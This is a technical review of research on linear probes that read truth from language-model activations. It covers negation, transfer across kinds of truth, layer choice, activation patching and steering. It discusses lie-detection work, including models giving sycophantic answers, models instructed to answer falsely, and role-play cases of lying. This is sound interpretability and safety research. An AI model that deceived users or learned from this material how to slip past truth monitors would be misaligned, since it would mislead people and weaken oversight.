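Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the negation failure with two directions. They approximate the activations on a statement as

$$\hat a = \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is the average for the dataset, $\tau$ is $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and $p$ is $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. The general truth direction $t_G$ always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative statements but from true to false in negated ones.

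A difference-in-means probe trained only on affirmative statements finds the sum $t_G+t_P$. The table shows the results for four sentences, assuming the two directions are perpendicular and $\mu$ is zero.

| Sentence | Truth | Activation | Probe score, $t_P$ as long as $t_G$ | Probe score, $t_P$ twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Uno" means "one" | True | $t_G+t_P$ | 2 | 5 |
| "Dos" means "enemy" | False | $-t_G-t_P$ | −2 | −5 |
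| "Dos" does not mean "enemy" | True | $t_G-t_P$ | 0 | −3 |
| "Uno" does not mean "one" | False | $-t_G+t_P$ | 0 | 3 |

If the directions are equally long, the probe can't distinguish true negated sentences from false ones. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe ranks the false ones above the true ones, which would produce accuracies below 50% like those Levinstein and Herrmann found.

Training on all four of these sentences repairs the probe. The two true ones average exactly $t_G$ and the two false ones $-t_G$, so in this idealised case the probe recovers the general direction from just four labels, which it could not do from thousands of affirmative sentences alone. Other features cancel because each Spanish word appears once in a true sentence and once in a false one, as does "not".

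Bürger and colleagues tested the idea on a post-trained Llama-3-8B, using six topics with affirmative and negated versions of each statement. They trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. Their classifier, which uses $t_G$ and corrects for negation and sentence length, averaged 93.9% accuracy, while ordinary logistic regression on the same training data averaged 94.5%. The fix therefore comes mainly from including negated sentences in the training data, as Marks and Tegmark had already found. The two directions explain why it works. Bürger and colleagues found the same structure in the pretrained version of the model.

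Transfer to other kinds of sentence was weaker. On statements joined by "and" or "or", which were not in the training data, their classifier averaged 75.1% and logistic regression 70.2%. They also tested it on 26 role-play scenarios in which the model sometimes had a reason to lie. In one, the model plays an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites, and a buyer asks about bugs. On 104 clear-cut replies, their classifier averaged 95% and logistic regression 79%, though one researcher decided by hand which replies were lies.

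Bürger and colleagues' results don't fully support the title of their paper. The two directions accounted for somewhat more than 60% of the variation related to truth across the six topics. After they removed both directions from the activations, a linear probe could still separate true sentences about cities from false ones. So the model also has features that correlate with truth on only one topic, and a method that uses only labels about cities could easily select one of those.

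### Larger models and other formats

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* attributes the negation failure to the model rather than the probe. Its probes were trained on affirmative statements about one topic and tested on the negated versions.

| Model | Topics (of six) with an AUROC above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, post-trained | 6 |

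The direction $t_P$ seems to matter less in more capable models. However, an AUROC just above 0.5 is a very weak criterion, and the result also depends on the layer. The study's four kinds of probe performed similarly on the more capable models, which is some evidence that the models' representations limit performance.

The study also trained probes on simple statements and tested them on questions with proposed answers, using the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B. The probes transferred to MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and to trivia questions. Adding example questions with answers to the prompt generally helped. On MMLU, the examples helped almost as much when three of the five answers were wrong, so the probes seem to respond to whether the final answer is correct rather than whether the whole text is truthful.

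More surprisingly, probes trained on simple statements generally had a higher AUROC on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself, even though the simple statements cover almost none of the exam material. This makes sense if training on labels locates something the model already represents, rather than teaching the probe to judge exam answers. The model lacks the knowledge to answer many exam questions, and labels on those questions provide no information about how it represents truth. Labels on easy statements would then be more useful for training, even when the test is hard.

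A good ranking doesn't guarantee a good cut-off between true and false. When the model answered each trivia question 20 times, 55.3% of its answers were correct. A probe trained on simple statements accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. That means it accepted 93% of the correct answers but also 65% of the wrong ones. A few labels from the new task could help set a stricter cut-off, even if the direction stays the same.

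### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, from February 2026, tested transfer more widely. Its main experiments use the post-trained Llama-3.3-70B and five kinds of truth:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
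| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information |

Probes trained on any one kind scored above 0.95 AUROC on held-out examples of that kind, and they transferred well to the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitional truths scored 0.99 on empirical ones. Negation may explain part of this transfer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the false statements for four of the kinds, sometimes by adding "not" to a true statement, so negation is a sign of falsehood in all four. Negation is less likely to explain transfer to the ethical examples, which describe an action and then call it either "wrong" or "not wrong".

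The probes failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. To collect these, the researchers first asked the model science and mathematics questions from MMLU. They then asked again, adding a biography of an expert user who favours a particular answer. In 8.5% of cases, the model switched from its original answer to the user's. The researchers paired these cases with ones in which the same expert favoured the model's original answer and the model kept it. The model agrees with the user in both kinds of case, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement.

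Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55 on this test. The unfamiliar format probably isn't the whole explanation, since *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found transfer from simple statements to MMLU answers, although with a smaller model. Uncertainty about the correct answer doesn't seem to explain it either, since the result was much the same when the researchers kept only questions the model had originally answered correctly.

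The probes also scored about 0.55 on the test with the dishonest persona, where the user expects falsehoods, so true statements count as lies. A probe that followed literal truth should score close to 0, and one that followed the user's expectations should score close to 1. A score near 0.5 suggests that the probes tracked neither in this setting.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best individual probe, including on both kinds of lie. The study concludes that a general truth direction exists but that training on one kind of truth fails to isolate it. It proposes a spectrum in which some directions serve every kind of truth, some several and some only one.

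### Measuring whether two probes agree

Researchers often compare directions by their cosine similarity. On this measure, the truth directions for different tasks can look almost unrelated, as Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues found in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025). But the measure treats every dimension as equally important. In the data for *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, nearly all the variation lay in fewer than 200 of 8,192 dimensions, and what a probe does in the rest has little effect on its scores. The study therefore weights the comparison by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test data:

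$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

This quantity, called Mahalanobis cosine similarity, is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. For example, in a space with two independent dimensions, the probes $(1,10)$ and $(1,-10)$ have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.98, so they seem nearly opposite. But if the activations have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 0.01 along the second, their Mahalanobis cosine similarity is +0.98, because the two probes give almost the same scores.

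To predict how well a probe will transfer to a new dataset, the study measures its weighted similarity to a probe trained on that dataset. This similarity explained 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets ($R^2=0.98$), while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%.

The relationship turns out to have little to do with truth. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, found it in three models and 24 datasets, some of which concern a writer's gender or ordinary text classification. $R^2$ was at least 0.93 in every condition. They also explain it mathematically. Let $s$ be the gap between a probe's average scores on the two classes, divided by the spread within each class. If the classes are equally common and the scores follow bell curves, then

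$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right), \qquad \cos_\Sigma \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The approximation for $\cos_\Sigma$ holds when the two classes are easy to separate with the best probe. Both quantities rise with $s$ and level off in a similar way, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line. At $s=1$, for instance, AUROC is 0.76 and the similarity is 0.45. At $s=2$, they are 0.92 and 0.71.

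The measure can show that two apparently unrelated probes do much the same thing, but researchers can't use it to predict whether a probe will work on unlabelled material, because training the comparison probe requires labels from that material. It is also less reliable for difference-in-means probes, for which Ying and colleagues report an $R^2$ of 0.79.

### Is the general direction missing or only hard to find?

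When a probe fails to transfer, the model may have no general truth direction, or it may have one that the training data was not enough to identify. For negation, the evidence clearly favours the second explanation. Adding negated sentences to the training data produced a direction that worked for both affirmative and negated sentences on topics outside the training set.

The case for a general direction that covers sycophantic lies is much weaker. Suppose a model represents factual truth along $u$ and honesty towards the user along a perpendicular direction $v$, and that one dataset varies only along $u$ and another only along $v$. A probe along $u+v$ then separates true from false in both datasets, even though the model represents nothing that factual truth and honesty have in common. A probe trained on all the datasets could therefore succeed without there being a general direction. A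 better test would leave out one kind of lie and check whether a probe trained on everything else can detect it. Liu and colleagues did something similar when they trained on 41 datasets and tested on new kinds of task. Their probes transferred well, but those tasks did not include sycophancy.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another. Repeating this gave five perpendicular directions that each worked across all the datasets. The information therefore isn't confined to a single direction, but all five could still be sums of narrower directions. With the shared directions removed, probes for individual datasets still worked on their own data but were near chance on most of the others.

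In another test, they erased everything in the activations that linearly predicted one kind of truth. New probes trained on the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own data, but transferred well to some of the remaining kinds and not at all to others. In a model fitted to these results, most of the transfer came from directions shared by three to six kinds of truth, rather than from one direction shared by all.

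A steering experiment gives another reason to doubt that the general direction is a single concept the model uses. The researchers added truth directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and measured the change in the ratio of the probability of a correct answer to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. On 1,024 factual questions, directions specific to one dataset raised this ratio by about 5% on average (0.05 in log terms), while general directions lowered it by about 7% (0.07 in log terms). The effects were larger where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and minimal where it favoured the wrong one.

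The study suggests that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which would make it poorly suited to factual questions. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. This fits the idea that the general direction is partly a sum of narrower ones. But the effects are small, and a model could represent truth in general without using that representation to recall facts.

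Better training data sometimes cannot help. When Haller and colleagues made the wording of statements less natural, even probes trained on the altered versions did worse, so narrow labels can't fully explain the drop. The activations for those statements seem to contain less information that a probe can read.

A small but varied set of labels can isolate a general truth direction, if one exists. If the model has only separate directions for different kinds of truth, each new kind of lie may need its own labels, and a developer can't label a kind of lie that nobody has thought of.

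### What post-training changes

Some of the failure on sycophancy may come from post-training. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* trained probes on four kinds of truth, leaving out ethical truth, and tested them on sycophantic lies in both pretrained and post-trained models. For the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, the AUROC was 0.74 in both pretrained versions but 0.59 and 0.62 in the post-trained ones. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models showed the same pattern only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more strongly.

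The study suggests that this change may help explain why post-trained models are more sycophantic. The comparison can't show that the change causes sycophancy, because post-training could alter both the representation and the behaviour without one causing the other. Either way, because of the change, transfer failures in assistants may make truth in pretrained models look more fragmented than it is.

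*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) found that linear probes worked better on post-trained models than on pretrained ones for plain statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Post-training may make factual truth easier to read while moving sycophantic answers further from it.

### What context changes

A probe trained on isolated sentences will often be used on claims that follow a document or a conversation. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, asked four post-trained models to support or refute a statement, with and without a relevant passage. For each statement, they subtracted the activations just before the false completion from those just before the true one. They then measured the angle between the vector obtained with the passage and the one obtained without it.

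The vectors were almost perpendicular in early layers and most similar in middle layers, but never identical. In later layers, the angle between them sometimes grew again. Passages that contradicted what a model had learned in training changed the direction more than passages that agreed with it.

These angles are only indirect evidence about truth. The true completion supports a true statement and refutes a false one. Swapping every true and false label would reverse both vectors and leave the angle between them unchanged. So Adarsh and colleagues measured how context changes the difference between supporting and refuting a statement.

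*Probing the Geometry of Truth* tested transfer to context more directly. Its probes, trained on isolated statements, also worked on questions about a passage and on summaries of news articles, so part of the direction carries over to text with context. But the passages in such datasets are mostly accurate, so these tests don't show whether a probe's output would match the passage or the facts when the two disagree.

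### Statements that are neither true nor false

A linear probe gives every text a score, including texts that have no truth value. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that most truth probes therefore rest on a mistaken assumption, that a model represents as false whatever it does not represent as true. To test this, they recombined letter patterns from real names to create statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", whose truth a model can't have learned. A difference-in-means probe nevertheless gave high scores to some such statements and to unfinished sentences. The revised version of *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* reports that true/false probes often classify such statements as true or false with high confidence.

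Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's alternative uses three linear probes to detect "true", "false" and "neither" separately, and combines their scores into three probabilities. It uses every token instead of only the last, and it can abstain. Across 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, they found a signal for "neither" distinct from both truth and falsehood. The signals for truth and falsehood were also not always exact opposites.

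But the "neither" signal may just detect unfamiliar words. Every statement in that category contains made-up names, and a model could easily represent that it has not seen them before. To show that a model represents the absence of a truth value, the experiment would need sentences with familiar words, such as requests or statements of taste. The stress test that mixed mathematics with political opinions came closer to this, and the methods gave the opinions a wide range of scores instead of placing them all in the middle.

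Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also point out that ordinary labels mark statements as true or false even when the model doesn't know which they are. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but the model may never have learned where Bissau is. The label then trains the probe to classify as false what the model represents as unknown. A few such cases do little harm among thousands of labels, but among ten they could noticeably shift the direction. This is another reason to prefer very easy statements when labels are few.

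Researchers also have to decide what counts as true. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) treats fictional statements as neither true nor false by default. It then relabels either these or statements about invented things as true and tests whether judgements of other statements change. The judgements tend to be more stable when the model is familiar with the relabelled material. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* instead labels the sentence about Frodo and the Ring true from the start. Labelled statements about cities and chemical elements fit either choice, so a researcher who cares how a probe treats fiction has to label some fictional statements too.

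## Where in the network truth can be read, and whether the model uses it

Most of the transfer results so far come from a single layer that the researchers picked in advance. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe on every layer of four post-trained models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They found that, at some layers, a probe can score perfectly on its own test and still label true negated sentences as false and false ones as true.

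### A probe at every layer

Poulis and colleagues used statements about cities and sums, and varied how many steps it takes to check them. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, truth became readable at these depths:

| Task | Example | Where probes succeed |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | Near perfect from layer 4 |
| One negated fact, or two facts joined by "and" | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | Early to middle layers |
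| Counting two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | Early to middle layers |
| Counting five or six cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | Late layers, and only partly |
| Arithmetic | 37 + 15 = 52. | Late layers |

The model can do the two-city task without counting, by checking whether both cities are in France. AUROC fell from about 1.0 with two cities to about 0.8 with three, and longer lists lowered it only slightly more. A probe trained on the two-city task scored only 0.57 on five cities, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five cities.

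Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth is readable early when the model only has to retrieve facts, and late or not at all when it has to compute and keep track of intermediate results. But they did not measure whether the models could answer the harder questions. A weak signal may just mean that the model had not worked out the answer by the end of the sentence. The harder statements are also longer.

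Truth can be readable from the activations even when it accounts for little of their variance. At layer 25, the probe's direction accounted for 17% of the variance on simple city statements, but only about 1% on sums with one operation and on lists of five cities. An unsupervised method that looks for the largest differences would probably miss truth on the sums and lists, but a probe trained with labels can still find it. A probe trained on single sums averaged 0.96 on the city statements in the first two rows of the table. Sums contain no geography, so the probe must have relied on a distinction that the model already represented for both subjects.

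### Negation and the two directions

In layers 4 to 10, the probe trained on plain city statements had an AUROC near 0 on their negated versions, meaning it ranked almost every false negated sentence above every true one. It ranked them correctly only in the middle layers.

Bürger and colleagues, who analysed layer 12, describe a general truth direction $t_G$ and a second direction $t_P$ that reverses under negation. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explains at every layer. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 0.38 of this variation and $t_G$ about 0.10. At layer 12 they explained about 0.33 each, and by layer 16 $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$, which was declining.

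These shares fit the probe's errors. As with the Spanish sentences earlier, a probe trained on affirmative statements labels negated ones backwards when $t_P$ is the longer direction, and can't separate true from false ones when the two directions are equally long. If the shares of variation reflect the directions' lengths, the probe should label negated statements backwards at layer 7, perform at chance on them at layer 12, and label them correctly in later layers.

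Poulis and colleagues infer that the two directions reflect a stage of the model's processing instead of a permanent feature of how it represents truth. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in Llama-2-13B. In its early layers, the axes separating true from false pointed in opposite directions for city statements and their negations. In later layers, the two axes became perpendicular and then aligned. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like "close association", which links Paris with France whether or not the sentence contains "not", and that later layers compute something closer to truth.

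If this is right, labels on simple facts at layer 7 identify association, which the model already represents, rather than truth. Moving to a later layer would help, but adding more labels of the same kind wouldn't.

### Asking the model to judge

The probes above read plain statements. Poulis and colleagues also put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, and trained new probes at the colon. For simple facts, the new probes' directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones in early and middle layers. The new directions were similar across different wordings of the instruction.

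Probes trained on plain city statements were also much less accurate at some layers when the researchers added the question and the answer cue. But probes trained with such instructions transferred better from arithmetic to city facts. Probes trained on sums with two operations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on city facts with every instruction, but transferred weakly without one.

The instruction alone doesn't explain the new direction. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but removed "Answer", the direction was close to the original. Replacing the colon with a full stop made little difference. After "Answer", the model has to prepare a reply, so the probe may partly detect that reply. But a meaningless opening phrase followed by "Answer:" did not improve transfer, so asking about correctness also seems to contribute.

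A user with few labels should therefore train and apply a probe with the same prompt, because a direction learned from labelled plain statements may not work once the prompt contains a question.

### Why researchers read the last token

Researchers read activations at the end of a statement because attention in these models can only bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. In "The city of Paris is in France", the activations at "Paris" can't yet depend on whether the statement is true.

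Truth can be read at the last word of a statement or at the full stop after it, but the full stop has an advantage. Marks and Tegmark found that activations at the last word sometimes varied mostly with the word itself, so that all sentences ending in "China" formed one cluster regardless of their truth. The full stop avoids this problem because it is the same in every sentence. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* uses the special token that ends the assistant's reply because it too carries little meaning of its own.

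Reading truth at the full stop isn't always safe. Marks and Tegmark found that in Llama-2-70B, information about the whole statement collected there for sentences about cities but not for sentences about Spanish translations. For long answers, some researchers instead read the activations at the exact words that give the answer.

### Activation patching

A probe can show that truth is readable from a model's activations, but the model might never use that information. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

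Activation patching does this by copying activations from one run of the model into another. Marks and Tegmark gave the model two solved examples, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They also ran a version with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and saved all the activations from that run. They then reran the Chicago version many times, each time replacing the activations at one token and one layer with the saved ones. If the replacement made "TRUE" more likely relative to "FALSE", the replaced activations had affected how the model labelled the statement.

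In Llama-2-13B, three groups of activations had a large effect. The first was at the city's name, where the model presumably represents which city it is. The second was at the end of the prompt, where the activations already encoded the word the model would output next. The third was at the last word of the statement and its full stop. Marks and Tegmark hypothesise that this third group stores whether the statement is true, and they took the activations for their probes from its last layer, layer 15 of 40.

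Probes at this position transferred well. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained on sentences such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their "smaller than" counterparts exceeded 95% accuracy on statements about Spanish translations. This held for logistic regression, difference-in-means and Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). The training data contained over 3,000 statements, so the result tests how well the direction generalizes, not how few labels are needed to find it.

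Transfer was worse in smaller models. In Llama-2-7B, the number sentences clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true sentences separated from false ones along opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", while in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated along the same direction. More general representations seem to appear both in later layers and in larger models.

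### Making false statements count as true

Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the directions affect the model's judgement. They took directions from probes trained on one subject and used them to change the activations for statements about another, Spanish vocabulary. They added the direction to the activations in the third group when a statement was false and subtracted it when the statement was true.

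To measure the effect, let $PD$ be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". For false statements, the normalised effect is

$$\frac{PD^{-}_{*}-PD^{-}}{PD^{+}-PD^{-}},$$

where $PD^{+}$ and $PD^{-}$ are the values for unaltered true and false statements, and $PD^{-}_{*}$ is the value for false statements after the change. If true statements normally get 0.6 and false ones −0.6, and the change raises the false ones to 0.42, the effect is 1.02/1.2, or 0.85. At 1, the model accepts false statements as confidently as it normally accepts true ones.

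| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference-in-means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference-in-means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
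| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference-in-means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Adding the direction found by a probe trained on facts about cities changed how the model judged Spanish words. This is some of the best evidence that labels can locate a distinction the model already uses, because the direction should not have had this effect if the probe had only combined facts about cities into a new category.

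The last row weakens that conclusion. Its probes were trained on text with no factual content, whose final word is either the most probable one or the hundredth most probable. They did poorly at classifying true statements, yet the difference-in-means direction had a large effect. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on the Spanish statements, which may explain part of the effect, but Marks and Tegmark say they could not account for it. Repeating the experiment on negated sentences, where truth and probability conflict, would be a stricter test.

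All three kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the smaller model logistic regression had much less effect on the output, perhaps partly because it made a smaller change. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it moved the average false training statement to the same probe score as the average true one. For difference-in-means, this moves the false average exactly onto the true average. The logistic regression direction makes an angle $\varphi$ with the difference in means, so adding it covers only a fraction $\cos^2\varphi$ of that distance. If only movement along the difference in means affected the output, a cosine of 0.36 between the directions would be enough to produce the effect of 0.13.

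A more accurate probe doesn't always have a larger effect. For Llama-2-13B, adding "smaller than" sentences to the "larger than" ones made the difference-in-means probe more accurate on Spanish words, but reduced its effect on false statements from 0.71 to 0.26.

### Information that the model doesn't seem to use

Later experiments more often find a gap between what probes read and what determines the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a post-trained Gemma-2-9B that they had instructed to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations at layer 20 into 16,384 features. They ranked the features once by how closely each aligned with the direction of Bürger and colleagues' probe, and again by how strongly a small change in each affected the model's answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of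 both rankings.

Removing features that ranked high on both lists reversed the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on the number removed. Removing 16 features that only the probe ranked highly reversed 6%, and removing random features reversed 1%. This difference was partly to be expected, because the answer was already known to be sensitive to the shared features. The probe's ranking also ignored how active each feature was, so it could rank mostly inactive features highly. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, removing the features they selected reversed 17.6% of answers. So a feature's alignment with a probe is a poor guide to whether the model uses it, but the probe still provides useful clues.

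The reversals did not make the model more truthful. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way. In Marks and Tegmark's table, the larger model was also generally easier to push towards "FALSE" than towards "TRUE". Some of the effect in both studies may come from removing support for "True" rather than reversing a judgement.

Two other attempts to change outputs along a probe's direction failed. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested 25 prompts for which Minerva-7B suppressed the correct answer. It reports that removing the probe's direction restored the answer for none of them, while removing a direction associated with the false answer restored it for 11. But the researchers removed the probe's direction from layers well after the point where falsehood was most readable.

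Jayabahu tried this in the secret-bit game, where the model must report the bit falsely to a rival. A probe could read the true bit perfectly, but adding the probe's direction to the activations produced no truthful reports at any of four strengths, with 1,000 rival trials at each. The largest addition was at most 8.6% of the typical length of the activations, so a stronger one might have worked. The model also never reported truthfully to a rival without any addition, so the experiment could not have detected a decrease in truthful reports.

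Judging a statement and producing a correct answer are different tasks, and a direction may help with only one. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* patched activations from a model's written reasoning into a run where it had to answer immediately. For each question, the researchers built a direction from the activations that led to the correct answer and those that didn't. Turning the model's last activation towards that direction raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on 25 tasks from 46% to 85%. Using the average direction for each task instead left accuracy at 46%. Each question's direction probably contains information about its answer that a shared direction cannot supply.

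Even if changing the direction a probe found doesn't change the model's output, the probe may have found a concept the model already had rather than learned a new one from the labels. The model may represent truth for other purposes, such as predicting how a document continues, and answer the question without using that representation. Showing that the model uses the direction is therefore strong evidence that it already had the concept, but isn't necessary to establish that.

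### Inference-Time Intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a linear probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in LLaMA-7B, a pretrained model, using question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. In each layer, the probes on most heads had close to chance accuracy, but the best probe, on a head in layer 14, reached 83.3% on held-out pairs.

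They then selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. While the model wrote its answer, they changed each selected head's output $a_h$ at every token to

$$a_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h,$$

where $\theta_h$ is the difference-in-means direction for that head, $\sigma_h$ is how much its output normally varies along that direction, and $\alpha$ is the strength. They chose $\alpha=15$, a shift of fifteen standard deviations.

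| Model | Truthful × informative | Truthful | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% | 31.6% | 25.7% |
| LLaMA-7B, with intervention | 43.5% | 49.1% | 25.9% |
| LLaMA-7B, few-shot prompting | 49.5% | 49.5% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA-7B, both | 51.4% | 53.5% | 32.5% |
| Alpaca | 32.5% | 32.7% | 27.8% |
| Alpaca, with intervention | 65.1% | 66.6% | 31.9% |

The first column multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could be perfectly truthful by always replying "I have no comment". When both methods could use the same questions, few-shot prompting scored higher than the intervention on this measure. The intervention also barely changed LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice accuracy, so it affected what the model wrote more than which answer the model assigned the highest probability.

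Li and colleagues say the method needs as few as 40 samples. The LLaMA-7B results in the table used 5% of the benchmark, about 40 questions, but each question has about seven labelled answers, which makes nearly 300 labels. Choosing the number of heads and the strength took 81 questions, or almost 600 labels. The well-known result for Alpaca used half the benchmark at a time, close to 3,000 labels. Truthfulness did level off early as they added training questions, which fits the idea that the direction is easy to find.

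The size of the improvement depended on the direction of the shift. In a separate comparison on LLaMA-7B, shifting along the difference-in-means direction raised the combined score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while using the probe's own weights raised it to 34.8% and a random direction to 31.2%. The same shifts also improved multiple-choice accuracy on benchmarks other than TruthfulQA by 1.5 to 5 percentage points.

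Later work has undermined the idea that the selected heads are where the model stores truth. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, repeated the experiment on Alpaca with 16 heads. Li and colleagues' shift worked much better at the heads chosen by probes than at random ones. Wang and Veitch then used pairs of true and false answers to optimise the change made at each set of heads. With these optimised changes, random heads generally worked as well as the selected ones, and both came close to the result of training all the heads. Of 24 random heads they tested individually, 5 worked this well, and none of the 5 had an accurate probe.

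A successful change at one location is therefore little evidence that truth is stored there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had already pointed out that such success does not show that the location is necessary or the best choice. The optimised changes are weaker evidence that the original direction meant anything, because training on true and false answers can teach a head to produce a new effect.

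The gains also seem to have disappeared on newer models. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) tested a reimplementation of the intervention on the post-trained Llama-3-8B. At the best of four strengths, 56% of answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 58% without the intervention. With only 100 questions, a two-point difference could easily be chance, but a gain as large as Alpaca's would have been obvious. Asking the model to reason step by step raised the score by 12 points on 200 questions.

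One possible reason is that post-training already makes models give many of the answers that the intervention brought out. Another is that the intervention applies the same shift to every answer. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) points out that this can spoil answers that were already correct. Its method intervenes only when a probe indicates a problem, and did better on TruthfulQA.

### Choosing a layer with few labels

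Most studies of simple facts use layers between about 30% and 50% of the way through the network, although they choose those layers in different ways.

| Study | Model | Layer | Depth | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | Llama-2-13B | 15 of 40 | 38% | Activation patching |
| Li and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | 14 of 32 | 44% | Most accurate head |
| Bürger and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 12 of 32 | 38% | Separation of true and false |
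| Tiwari and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | 20 of 42 | 48% | Close to the best layer in earlier work |
| *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* | Minerva-7B | not given | 32% | Falsehood most readable |

Adarsh and colleagues also found that probes were most accurate in middle layers across all their models and datasets. *DePass* (2025) instead reports that accuracy improved with depth and often exceeded 90% in middle-to-late layers. Its data included TruthfulQA, where judging an answer may take more processing than recalling where a city is.

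These figures mostly describe where a probe does best on the kind of data it was trained on, and the best layer for unfamiliar data may be later. Poulis and colleagues found that probes in Llama-3.1-8B transferred well among plain, negated and joined city statements at every sampled depth from 60% to 90% of the way through the network. At 38%, the two directions were still about equal.

Searching for the best layer also takes labels. Suppose a user trains a probe on each of 32 layers and compares them on 20 further labelled statements. If the probes' answers were all independent random guesses, there would be a 49% chance that at least one probe got 15 or more right. Real layers resemble their neighbours, which makes such flukes less common, but 15 out of 20 from the best of 32 layers is still weak evidence. Under the earlier bound for ready-made candidates, searching 32 layers instead of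 fixing one raises the number of labels needed for the guarantee by about 35 if one layer is perfect, and by about 690 if none is.

The bigger problem is that an early layer can pass the validation test for the wrong reason, and more labels of the same kind don't fix this. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* picked the earliest layer with the highest validation score. On the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B, this gave a layer near the middle for most probes, but it would have given layers 4 and 5 for two of them. One of those two was trained on statements that followed instructions to be honest or dishonest, and the other on a "Yes" and a "No". An early layer can easily tell such instructions or words apart. For these probes, the researchers instead chose layers 22 and 36, using a different dataset in which the model plays a role and either deceives someone or tells the truth.

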